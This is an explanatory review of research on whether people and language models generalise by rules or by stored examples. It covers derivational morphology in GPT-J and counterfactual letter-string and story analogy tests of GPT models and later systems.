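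Hahn and Chater also require a system to consult a rule or an example before it counts as using one. A driver stops at a red light because she knows the traffic laws, whereas a planet obeys Newton's laws without knowing them. By this standard, a network trained by backpropagation uses neither rules nor similarity, because it stores no past inputs and doesn't match new inputs against anything. Similar inputs lead to similar outputs in such a network, but Hahn and Chater compare this to similar rocks making similar splashes. When researchers call a trained network "exemplar-based", they usually mean only that its answers resemble those of an exemplar model.

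### Why the same answers fit both

Different processes can give identical answers, and then the answers alone can't show which process was used. In one experiment that Hahn and Chater discuss, an imaginary animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. A program could apply this as a rule, or it could compare each animal with a prototype that has all three features and accept any that is similar enough. A network with a single layer of connections could produce the same classifications by adding up its inputs.

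Both kinds of theory are also very flexible, because their predictions depend on which rule people are assumed to use, or which features they notice and how much weight they give each one. In experiments on artificial grammars, people memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings made from different letters follow the same rules. They do slightly better than chance. This could mean that they learned the rules, or that they remembered a string such as MSSX as "one letter, a different one twice, then a third" and compared the new strings with that.

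Extrapolation is more informative. After people learn to press a button longer for larger shapes, they respond to a shape larger than any they have seen by pressing longer than they ever have. As with "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", a nearest-neighbour program can't do this but a very small network can. The result is therefore evidence against people using stored examples, but it doesn't establish that they use a rule.

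Hahn and Chater conclude that one experiment can seldom distinguish rules from similarity in general, though it can distinguish between two fully specified models. They also doubt that either alone could explain thinking, because everyday rules have endless exceptions and comparison with examples works badly when many features are irrelevant. Western legal systems use both, with statutes as the rules and precedents as the examples.

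### The partial-exposure test

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, devised a test that uses only a system's answers. They define the distinction more loosely than Hahn and Chater do. In their definition, a rule-based learner uses the fewest features that will separate the categories, and an exemplar-based learner uses many or all of the features.

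The learner sees coloured shapes labelled "dax" or "fep". Green things are daxes and purple things are feps, whatever their shape. The learner then has to label a green circle, which it has never seen. Each learner gets only one of three versions of the training.

The last column of the table comes from the generalised context model, with equal attention to colour and shape, each mismatch counted as 1, and c = 2. An item that differs from the green circle in one feature has a similarity of exp(−1) = 0.368, and one that differs in both has a similarity of exp(−2) = 0.135.

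| Version | Training items | Answer of a rule-based learner | Exemplar model's probability of "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond: dax. Purple circle: fep. | Either, since a colour rule and a shape rule both fit | 0.50 |
| Zero shot | Green diamond: dax. Purple diamond: fep. | Dax | 0.73 |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond: dax. Purple diamond: fep. Purple circle: fep. | Dax | 0.59 |

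In the partial-exposure version, green diamonds appear twice as often as each of the other items, which keeps the two labels equally common. The total for "dax" is therefore 2 × 0.368 = 0.736, the total for "fep" is 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503, and the probability of "dax" is 0.736 ÷ 1.239, or 0.59. (Dasgupta and colleagues simplify this and treat the exemplar learner as undecided.)

The purple circle gives a rule-based learner no reason to change its answer, because colour still explains every label. An exemplar-based learner becomes less likely to answer "dax", because it now remembers a fep that resembles the green circle. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure exemplar bias as accuracy in the zero-shot version minus accuracy with partial exposure. The cue-conflict version measures whether the learner favours one feature over the other from the start.

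The test shows how many features a learner uses, but not whether it stores examples. If the exemplar model puts all its attention weight on colour, its probability of "dax" is 0.88 both with and without the purple circle, so the test would classify it as a rule-based learner.

Dasgupta and colleagues state that people typically answer "dax" after partial exposure, but their study did not test people. They cite earlier experiments that found both kinds of generalisation in people.

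Of the several kinds of network tested, one learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Every test review contained the word. When no training review did, the network classified 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly. It classified only 30 per cent correctly when its training also included reviews with the word, all of the opposite sentiment to the test reviews. An undecided learner would have scored about 50 per cent, so the result also reflects a bias towards the word, which is much easier to learn than sentiment.

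Networks that classified photographs of faces showed the same pattern. In one case, adding photographs of blond women to the training set reduced a network's accuracy at recognising blond men as men from 75 to 60 per cent. Across six pairs of features, some of the drop remained after Dasgupta and colleagues allowed for which feature was easier to learn. They also argue that the networks were not just learning a correlation between hair colour and sex, because the drop disappeared when they used a different training set with an equally strong correlation. But that training set included some examples of the combination being tested, which makes it a weak control.

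### Examples in the weights and examples in the prompt

A transformer can learn from examples during training, which changes its weights, or after training from examples in the prompt (the input someone gives it), which can guide its answer without changing its weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used the partial-exposure test to compare the two in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. In the experiments with small transformers, each item was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature.

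| Model | Where the examples were | Earlier training | How it generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Weights | None | By rule |
| Small transformer | Prompt | Prompts that either a rule or a comparison with examples could solve | By example |
| Small transformer | Prompt | Prompts that required a rule | By rule |
| Language model, 1 billion weights | Prompt | Ordinary text | By example |
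| Language model, 70 billion weights | Prompt | Ordinary text | Partly by rule |

The language models received colour and shape words with nonsense labels. A model with 7 billion weights fell between the other two. Chan and colleagues suggest that language has a lot of rule-like structure, and that only large models learn it. The third row of the table makes this plausible, because it shows that suitable training can change how a transformer uses its prompt, but it doesn't show that ordinary text changed the large model. Making the small transformers bigger also didn't make them more rule-based.

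The result for weights differs from the results for the networks that classified reviews and faces, which also learned by changing their weights but generalised more like exemplar models. Each feature had its own half of the list in the small transformers' inputs, which may have made it easier to use one feature and ignore the other.

Later work also suggests that transformers have no general tendency to learn rules in their weights. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reports that transformers relied on similar cases in their training data in experiments on five basic mathematical tasks. The study then trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, to quote the rule for addition and follow it at each step. After training on numbers of up to five digits, the model could add numbers of up to twelve digits. How a transformer generalises seems to depend heavily on what its training rewards.

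### From past tenses to invented adjectives

Linguists have argued about rules and examples since at least 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs. The network had no explicit rule for adding *-ed*, but they argued that such a network could still behave as if it followed one. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised the model in 1988. With others, they developed the view that people form regular past tenses by rule and irregular ones through memory and analogy. Children's errors, such as "goed", seem to support a rule, but Hahn and Chater point out that exemplar models also overextend patterns.

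Invented words offer a better test, because nobody can have memorised their forms. Jean Berko introduced the method in 1958 by asking children for the plural of "wug". People often judge "splang" to be the past tense of the invented verb "spling" because "spling" sounds like "sing" and "ring", even though *-ed* is far more common. In 2003, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes compared rule-based and analogy-based models of the English past tense.

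Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to GPT-J, a language model with about 6 billion weights, in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*. GPT-J's training text is public, so they could give a rule learner and an exemplar model the same words it had learned from.

One study examined how English turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in *-able* usually take *-ity* ("availability"), and those ending in *-ish* take *-ness* ("selfishness"). Adjectives ending in *-ive* and *-ous* are less predictable, as in "sensitivity" but "attractiveness". These less predictable adjectives are more useful for telling rules from stored examples, because for the regular ones a rule and a comparison with similar words give the same answer.

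The researchers generated 50 invented adjectives for each ending and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the training text. They then used 12 prompts to measure which of the two nouns had the higher probability under GPT-J.

The rule learner, from Albright and Hayes's work, compares similar word pairs and builds increasingly general rules from what they have in common. Each rule gets a reliability score based on how often it works where it applies, adjusted for small samples. The model applies the most reliable matching rule to a new word. The exemplar model is the generalised context model, using similarity of sound instead of distance between pictures. One version of each model counted every word once, however common it was (counting *types*), and the other counted every occurrence (counting *tokens*).

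The models predict different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule learner's most reliable matching rule adds *-ity* to words in *-tive*, so both versions of it predict "pepulativity". The exemplar model that counts types predicts the same, because 88 nouns formed from adjectives in *-lative* end in *-ity* and 27 end in *-ness*. But one of the closest words is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". The exemplar model that counts tokens therefore predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

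The next table shows how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Ending | Invented example | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | **68.8%** |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | **70.3%** |

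Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy and that their findings refute an explanation by rules. The table supports a weaker conclusion. The exemplar model that counts tokens matched GPT-J best on both variable endings, but for *-ive* its lead of 2.6 percentage points over the rule learner that counts tokens was not statistically significant. For *-ous* its lead was clearer, at 4.6 points over the next-best model. The exemplar model that counts types did worse than both rule learners on both endings, so comparing examples improved the match only when combined with counting every occurrence. Even the best model disagreed with GPT-J about three times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing.

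### Does GPT-J remember regular words?

The second part of the evidence comes from real words. GPT-J might form regular nouns by rule and use analogy only for the variable endings, as Pinker and Prince's side proposed for past tenses. On that theory, people don't store a regular form such as "selfishness" because they can build it, so how often they have met the word should make no difference.

Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J on adjectives with ten different endings, choosing those whose noun occurred in the training text with either *-ity* or *-ness*, but not both. They measured the model's confidence as the difference in log probability between the noun that occurred and the one that didn't. Confidence was higher for nouns that occurred over 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer, with every prompt and every adjective ending, even the most regular ones. The effect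 was greatest where *-ity* and *-ness* competed most, and the degree of competition accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in its size. An exemplar model predicts this, because a strong memory of the word itself has more influence when similar words take different suffixes.

These results are good evidence that GPT-J stores regular words, and they count against the theory that it builds them only by rule. They are weaker evidence about how it forms new words. A system could remember "selfishness" and also have a rule that adds *-ness* to adjectives ending in *-ish*. The memory would raise its confidence in "selfishness", but "friquishness" would still come from the rule. Hofmann and colleagues mention that language models might memorise examples but generalise only by rules. The frequency effects cannot exclude this for the regular endings, where every model matched GPT-J equally well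 on invented words.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, question whether stored examples and rules can be separated at all in a neural network. In Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense model, the same weights encoded both particular verbs and the general pattern. Houghton and Kapatsinski think "rule" and "exemplar" may be two descriptions of one set of weights.

Houghton and Kapatsinski also show that a learner with no abstract classes can appear to learn them. An earlier study had found that GPT-2 small, an early language model, began to distinguish verbs like "give" from verbs like "go" about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within each group. This suggested that the model learned abstract classes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same measures to simulated learners that kept every verb separate and had no classes. One of these learners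 also appeared to learn classes first in 85 per cent of runs. The measure for classes required only a consistent difference, however small, while the measure for individual verbs required a difference above a fixed size.

### Comparing the models with people

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. They gave the same choices to GPT-4, which is newer and more capable than GPT-J, though old by 2026. All the systems agreed well with people about *-able* and *-ish*. For the variable endings, the table shows how often each system matched the more popular human choice.

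| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | 72% | 68% | **76%** | 70% | 63% | 44% |
| -ous | 56% | 52% | **64%** | 52% | 50% | 40% |

People's choices were closest to those of the exemplar model that counts each word once. Someone who has read "manipulativeness" many times still seems to count it only once when forming a new word, whereas both language models behaved more like the models that count every occurrence. Consistent with this, people find a rare word such as "precancellation" more familiar than its frequency would suggest, because they recognise its parts. GPT-J gave words with recognisable parts no such advantage.

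GPT-4 matched people's preferences less often than random guessing would. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely more on word frequency, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The two models' scores also come from different methods, because the researchers could not obtain GPT-4's probabilities and had to ask it directly for its preference. The volunteers were mostly university-educated, and their preferences may differ from those of the people who wrote the training text.

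Later studies tested other models on invented words. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested models on the plurals of invented words in four languages, and found that a language's number of speakers predicted their accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested small transformers on 15 invented Spanish verbs. When the irregular pattern was rare in training, the transformers produced the expected stem 43 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people. Surprisingly, their scores fell when the pattern was common.

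When a pattern is regular, a model's accuracy on invented words can't show whether it applies a rule or uses stored examples. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) found that some language models were highly accurate on both real and invented Arabic words, and took this as a sign that they apply rules. But GPT-J was also highly accurate on *-ish*, where the exemplar model and the rule learner make the same predictions.

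*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) used a better contrast. People learned a new verb in active sentences without learning what it meant, so they could not have copied a familiar verb with a similar meaning. They still almost always extended it correctly to the passive. Language models did consistently worse on the passive sentences, and succeeded when they could relate the new verb to one they knew. This suggests that people have something closer to a rule here, while the models depend more on resemblance.

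Researchers who can access a model's internal values can test for a rule more directly. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies the choice between "a" and "an", which depends only on the next sound. Language models represent each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, and the study found that the information relevant to this choice lies along a single direction in the space of these lists. It tests models on invented items that differ only along that direction. If a model's choice changes with the item's position along it, the model is using only that feature, which is what Dasgupta and colleagues mean by a rule.

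### What linguists mean by "analogy"

For word formation, Hofmann and colleagues define analogy as inferring a form D from A, B and C, where C *sounds like* A and D is to C as B is to A. For example, "pepulative" becomes "pepulativeness" because it sounds like "manipulative", which becomes "manipulativeness". Their 2024 preprint is more explicit, and describes analogical processes as "similarity operations on stored exemplars". Linguists have long used "analogy" this way and still do, as in the title *Compound interpretation is based on analogy* (2026). Someone who reads that a language model generalises by analogy may instead think of the comparison between Rutherford's atom and the solar system. Hofmann and colleagues encourage this reading by introducing analogy with the example "moon is to planet as planet is to sun", in which the relation matters and the objects differ.

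The result therefore supports the claim that GPT-J reasons by analogy on the broad definition, since its choices for new words depend on their resemblance to known ones. It provides almost no evidence about whether GPT-J does so on the relational definition. The formula resembles a picture problem about bread and lemons, but the model did not have to work out a relation from one pair and apply it to another. The researchers supplied both nouns, and the model's preference depended on which known words sounded most like the new one, a case of surface similarity in the terms used for children's matching.

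A relational test would use a case where the sound of a word and the relation in the example suggest different answers. A researcher could tell a model that "selfish" becomes "selfishity" in an imaginary dialect, then ask what "foolish" becomes. Applying the relation would give "foolishity", even though every similar word in the model's training points to "foolishness".

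## Testing language models with altered problems

The question about "selfishity" is useful because the example in the prompt and the model's training text suggest different answers. Researchers have tested language models in this way since 2023, often with puzzles about strings of letters. Their main worry is contamination, where a model's training text included the test questions or very similar ones. A model trained on much of the public internet may answer correctly from memory, so a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked it out.

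Letter-string puzzles clearly carry this risk, because Hofstadter introduced them in 1985 and several web pages discuss them. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) asked ChatGPT for examples of such puzzles, and it produced some. They call this circumstantial evidence about GPT-3, the OpenAI model they were writing about, because ChatGPT was trained on more text. Few outside researchers can see a model's training text, and even those who can would struggle to show that nothing in it resembles a given puzzle.

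A more practical remedy is to change the problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the name "counterfactual tasks" for these altered problems, such as arithmetic in base nine, where 5 + 6 = 12. The models tested, which included GPT-4, beat chance on most of the altered tasks, but the paper concludes that their ability rested at least partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

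### One puzzle in two alphabets

If abc changes to abd, what does ijkl change to? Most people would replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer ijkm. Now suppose the puzzle comes with a new alphabet, in which e and m have changed places:

```
usual:    abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz
altered:  abcdmfghijklenopqrstuvwxyz
```

The puzzle itself is the same as before, but the letter after l is now e.

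| How the solver might answer | Usual alphabet | Altered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces the last letter with the next one in the given alphabet. | ijkm | ijke |
| It continues the familiar alphabet. | ijkm | ijkm |
| It replaces the last letter with d, as in the example. | ijkd | ijkd |

With the usual alphabet, the first two methods give the same answer. With the altered alphabet, they give different answers, much as matching by looks and matching by relations do in a cross-mapped picture problem. The third method's answer, ijkd, follows a rule that fits the example but is less abstract than the rule most people choose. A researcher who marks ijkd as wrong should at least record it separately from an answer like ijkq, which follows no obvious rule.

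### GPT-3 against students

The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which appeared in a journal in 2023. (Keith Holyoak also helped design LISA.) Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem without training it on any of them. One kind used letter strings and involved six types of change.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
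| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde |
| Successor | abcd → abce |
| Predecessor | bcde → acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcd → abcd |
| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde |

In the simplest problems, the second string differed from the first only in its letters. Harder ones added up to three other changes at once, such as doubling the letters, reversing their order or replacing them with numbers. GPT-3 did better overall than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times as high. Its accuracy tended to be lower on the same kinds of problem as the students', with a correlation of 0.7. GPT-3 also did well on puzzles that went from letters to words, such as "if abc changes to abd, what does cold, cool, warm change to?"

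Webb and colleagues had anticipated the worry about contamination, so they invented a new test, the digit matrices, in which the solver works out the rules governing the rows and columns of a three-by-three grid of numbers and fills in the last cell. GPT-3 beat 40 students on this test as well. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later replicated the digit-matrix effects with another model, Mixtral-8x7B. Because the grids were new, a model could not have memorized the exact questions, but the rules come from a well-known intelligence test, so it could still have been trained on grids of the same general type.

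The study also reported weaknesses. GPT-3's letter-string scores fell when the researchers removed the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern" or wrote the puzzle as a sentence. Students clearly beat it at matching stories by their causes. In an informal trial with the medical problem that Gick and Holyoak had used, GPT-3 found the intended solution after reading the analogous military story but not when it saw the problem alone, so it probably wasn't just reciting a published answer. It missed the solution when the researchers added two irrelevant stories and found it again when they told it to consider what it had read, which is much the same pattern that people show.

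### People cope better with new alphabets

Hodel and West put the whole alphabet in a new order:

```
xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
```

They also made the steps larger, so that xylk changed to xylb, which skips w. GPT-3 scored below 10 per cent on four of the six kinds of change. It did about as well as before at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, perhaps because neither requires a letter that isn't already in the string. The 121 students in the study scored about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. Hodel and West offered another explanation for GPT-3's human-like pattern of difficulty. People may write down fewer solutions to hard problems, which would leave a model with fewer to learn from.

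*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) varied the alphabet more systematically. Melanie Mitchell, who had built Copycat with Hofstadter, and Martha Lewis moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, made seven alphabets of each kind, and also used alphabets of non-letter symbols. People's accuracy stayed fairly constant across all these alphabets. The accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell when letters moved, and fell sharply again with symbols.

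Later that year, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) added harder problems and brought the number of participants to 263. The table gives accuracy averaged over the usual and altered alphabets. The last two columns leave out the symbol alphabets, and so does GPT-3's figure for one further change.

| | Only the letters differ | One further change | Two | Three |
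|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

People do much better than the models only on the simplest problems. On the hardest, people get about one in four right, and both people and models do so badly that altering the alphabet makes little difference. The claim that people reason robustly where these models didn't therefore rests mostly on results from the simplest problems.

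A model might have failed because it didn't understand that the alphabet had changed. Lewis and Mitchell checked this by asking which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 answered at least 93 per cent of these questions correctly in every kind of alphabet, even when they involved letters that had moved. GPT-3.5 was much less reliable. With two letters moved, it got only 49 per cent right when asked for the letter before one of the affected letters, so it may have failed some of the analogies because it misunderstood the alphabet.

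### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed that the models' real difficulty was counting. They argued that a solver must work out a letter's position in a shuffled alphabet to see how it has changed, and that language models of the time counted badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs, using Hodel and West's alphabet.

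An example in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's (2024) preprint of the same title shows how this worked. The first string, qahv, changed to qahm, and GPT-4 had to change kwbf in the same way. It wrote a program to look up the letters' positions, counting from 0, though nobody had told it to use a program or that positions mattered. The positions in the first string went from 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17, so the last letter had moved two places. GPT-4 then moved f two places and got the correct answer, kwbt.

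With programs, GPT-4 scored about as well as the human participants, 99 of whom solved problems with steps of one letter and 97 with steps of two. Without them it scored 21.7 per cent, far below people. Webb and colleagues added three useful controls:

- They told the version that could run programs not to do so. It scored 22.5 per cent, so the improvement did come from running programs and not from some other difference between the versions.
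- They let ordinary GPT-4 write out its reasoning before answering. This helped somewhat, but it remained well below people.
- They asked GPT-4 only how far apart two letters were in a shuffled alphabet. It got 10.8 per cent right, although the true answer was never more than two steps in either direction.

Hodel and West published their problems before training ended for this version of GPT-4, so the model could have seen them. The preprint therefore also reports a test with a new alphabet, which gave nearly identical results.

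The comparison with people is based on small samples. In the preprint, GPT-4 with programs attempted 60 problems at each step size, and the tables of its errors imply that it solved 40 at the first step size and 30 at the second. Across both step sizes, it failed all 20 "fix the sequence" problems and 14 of the 20 sorting problems. However, 16 of its 20 wrong answers on "fix the sequence" followed another rule that fitted the example.

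### Is counting part of the analogy?

Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded. In one of the shuffled problems, bfzt changes to bfzn, and the solver has to change pdic in the same way. The solver only needs to see that n comes right after t in the shuffled alphabet and s right after c, which gives pdis. This doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. Lewis and Mitchell also point out that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string problems to study general mechanisms of analogy, and deliberately kept arithmetic out of them.

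They are right that solvers can do without numbered positions, at least when the steps are one letter long. But their own check tested only whether GPT-4 could take a step ("what comes after t?"), and an analogy also requires the solver to recognise one ("how did t become n?"). GPT-4 took steps almost perfectly, while Webb and colleagues found it very poor at something close to recognising them. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, so we may not be able to combine their results. If we can, GPT-4 was mainly failing to describe the example, and could often apply the change to the new problem once a program had supplied the description.

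The same disagreement arose over the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME). Webb and colleagues treat finding the positions as preparing the input for analogical reasoning, much as someone else prepares the list of relations that SME starts from. Hofstadter's group considers finding the right description a large part of making an analogy. By the relational definition, GPT-4 and its programs solved many of these analogies, since together they went from a shuffled puzzle to an answer that followed the relation. GPT-4 by itself mostly failed, even if the step it missed is described as counting.

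Counting also can't easily explain all the failures. Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices by moving the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's went from 72 to 77. GPT-4 could locate the empty cell in all nine positions, so it could parse the new layout. When the researchers replaced the digits with symbols instead, neither people nor GPT-4 did noticeably worse. Here, GPT-4 seems to have handled unfamiliar items but depended on a familiar format. Perhaps a model trained to continue text is better at filling an empty cell at the end.

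### Altered alphabets in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi gave five newer models the shuffled-alphabet test from Webb and colleagues' reply. Each model answered 600 problems with steps of one letter and 600 with steps of two.

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps | Weakest task with two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
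| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% | Extend the sequence, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.5% | 85.3% | Fix the sequence, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.7% | 76.0% | Sort, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.3% | 62.7% | Fix the sequence, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.7% | 29.5% | Fix the sequence, 7% |

Four of the five models beat the human participants in the reply, who had averaged 51.5 per cent with two-letter steps, and GPT-5.4 made hardly any mistakes. Language models no longer generally fail when the alphabet changes. GPT-5.4's score depended on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before answering. On low effort, it scored 89.3 per cent with one-letter steps. The other four models ran on their default settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how much computation each one used.

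Qwen scored only 3 per cent on "fix the sequence", compared with 63 per cent overall, but it may have found a rule other than the intended one. In an example from Lewis and Mitchell, bfghi changes to efghi, and the solver must change hirkl in the same way. The intended answer is hijkl, which repairs the sequence, but a solver who thinks the rule is "replace the first letter with e" will answer eirkl. Long and colleagues did not sort the errors by type and counted only exact matches with the intended answer, so a model that consistently preferred a simpler rule would score close to zero.

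Contamination may also be a problem again, because the study used a single shuffled alphabet and Webb and colleagues had put their problems online. A model trained in 2026 may well have had them in its training data. Recall probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5.4's score, because the score improved with more reasoning effort, and recalling a published answer shouldn't depend much on effort. Testing with a newly shuffled alphabet would settle the question, and making one takes seconds.

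### Stories with misleading matches

Story problems test relations that are closer to everyday life. Webb and colleagues used 18 sets of stories by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, including the one about Mrs Jackson. The solver reads her story and then chooses between two stories about a sailor. In one he takes revenge for a refusal, and in the other he loses patience first. Both sailor stories have the same characters and events, so only the causes should decide the answer.

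Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4's choices depended partly on the order of the candidate stories. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when that story came second. People scored 78 per cent either way.

The other was how closely the wording of the correct story matched the original. In one problem, a mule looks at some pears and thinks they seem rotten, and in the correct match a girl looks at some records and thinks they look bad. The correct story follows the original almost sentence by sentence, while the incorrect story does not. When the researchers reworded the correct stories to remove these parallels, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70. With only 18 stories, it is hard to tell whether the rewording affected GPT-4 more than people, but the drop in people's accuracy suggests that they had been using the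 wording too.

Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, give a stronger reason to distrust these 18 problems. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then picked the candidate whose list was closer to the first story's. This was right for 78 per cent of the problems, while people and Llama 3.1-70B scored 85 per cent and GPT-4o scored 82. BERT's numbers may capture something about causes, but a test on which a bare measure of similarity does this well can't show that a model compares causes. The problems that were hard for the models were also mostly different from those that were hard for people. Only GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models, had scores that correlated significantly with people's across the 18 problems.

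A better test includes wrong stories that look more like the first story than the right one does. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reviews a 2024 study that tested six models this way. The models did worst when the correct story looked different from the first and the wrong one looked similar. None matched people overall, though GPT-4 came close when the correct story also looked similar. In an older test, reviewed in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), people's accuracy fell slightly as the texts got longer, while the models' accuracy fell much more, especially GPT-4's.

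McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) found the usual choice between two stories trivially easy, so in *When Models Know More Than They Say* they made the 2024 test harder by having a model score 20 candidates for how well they paralleled a given story. Two stories count as parallel if they illustrate the same proverb. For example, a story in which someone recalls how the struggles of starting a business made them better parallels one about a village presenter who grows stronger with each obstacle. Some of the wrong candidates resembled the given story on the surface.

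GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both placed a true parallel above a false one 89 per cent of the time. Two small Llama 3 models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, did so 49 and 45 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The strong models don't go by surface resemblance alone. However, the 89 per cent is an average over easy and hard pairs, so these models could be weaker on the pairs where surface resemblance is misleading.

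People still do better than language models on some recent tests. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents 200 puzzles in which coloured grids stand for real objects or events. In one, teal cells are ice and red cells are hot water. Ice that touches hot water melts, and both become cold water, shown in blue, with the total number of cells unchanged. The solver sees a few examples and must work out the result for a new grid. Undergraduates solved the puzzles reliably, and a range of language models did worse.

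A model could fail these puzzles because it has trouble reading shapes in a grid, which is why Chen and colleagues expected pictures to help with some of them. A solver could also succeed without drawing the intended analogy. The puzzle they consider the most abstract is based on Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of six people solved it, but a solver could get it right without thinking of planets by noticing that the number of purple cells stayed the same.

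### Making the test fair

People and models should answer the same items under instructions as similar as possible. The results also depend on which people are tested. Hodel and West's students did about as well with a shuffled alphabet and two-letter steps as with the original problems, while the online participants in Webb and colleagues' reply got only about half of such problems right. A model that scored 60 per cent could therefore be above or below "human level", depending on the study. Lewis and Mitchell showed their human participants a worked example first. They tried giving the models one too, but reported the results from a shorter prompt because the models did better with it. Trying several prompts helps researchers avoid blaming a model for errors caused by a badly worded question.

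It is as important to study wrong answers as right ones. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample, 39 per cent of people's errors followed another valid rule, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. When GPT-4 could run programs, its share rose to 38 per cent. Its errors became more like people's as well as less frequent, which supports Webb and colleagues' view more strongly than the improvement in its score alone.

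The researcher should also test each step separately, in the same alphabet as the analogy. The following questions might do this for the alphabet with e and m swapped.

| Question | Right answer | What an error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Which letter comes after l? | e | The model can't use the new alphabet. |
| How many steps is it from l to e? | One | It can't recognise a step in the new alphabet. |
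| If the last letter moves on one step, what does ijkl become? | ijke | It can't apply a rule even when someone states it. |
| If abc changes to abd, what does ijkl change to? | ijke | If it got the others right, it isn't carrying the relation over. |

The separate scores show the best the model could do on the whole problem. Suppose it recognises a step 60 per cent of the time and takes one correctly 95 per cent of the time. If those errors are independent, it would solve only about 0.60 × 0.95 = 57 per cent of the analogies even if it always carried the relation over. A score of 55 per cent would then be close to the best possible, so only a much lower score, such as 25 per cent, would be a sign of trouble with analogy.

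## Looking inside the network

Testing each step of a problem separately helps locate a language model's mistakes, but it doesn't show how the model gets an answer right. Suppose a model completes "hot is to cold as big is to what?" with "small". It may have worked out how the first two words are related and applied that relation to the third, or it may just have produced a word that often appears near "big". Researchers who have a network's weights can read and change any number the network computes, and they use three main kinds of test to study how it reaches an answer.

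| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Treats internal states as points in a space and measures distances and directions | The states form a regular pattern, for example by relation | Whether the network uses the pattern |
| Probing | Trains a small separate classifier to read something, such as a relation, from the states | The states contain information from which the classifier can work out the answer | Whether the network uses that information, and whether it is the intended information or something that goes with it |
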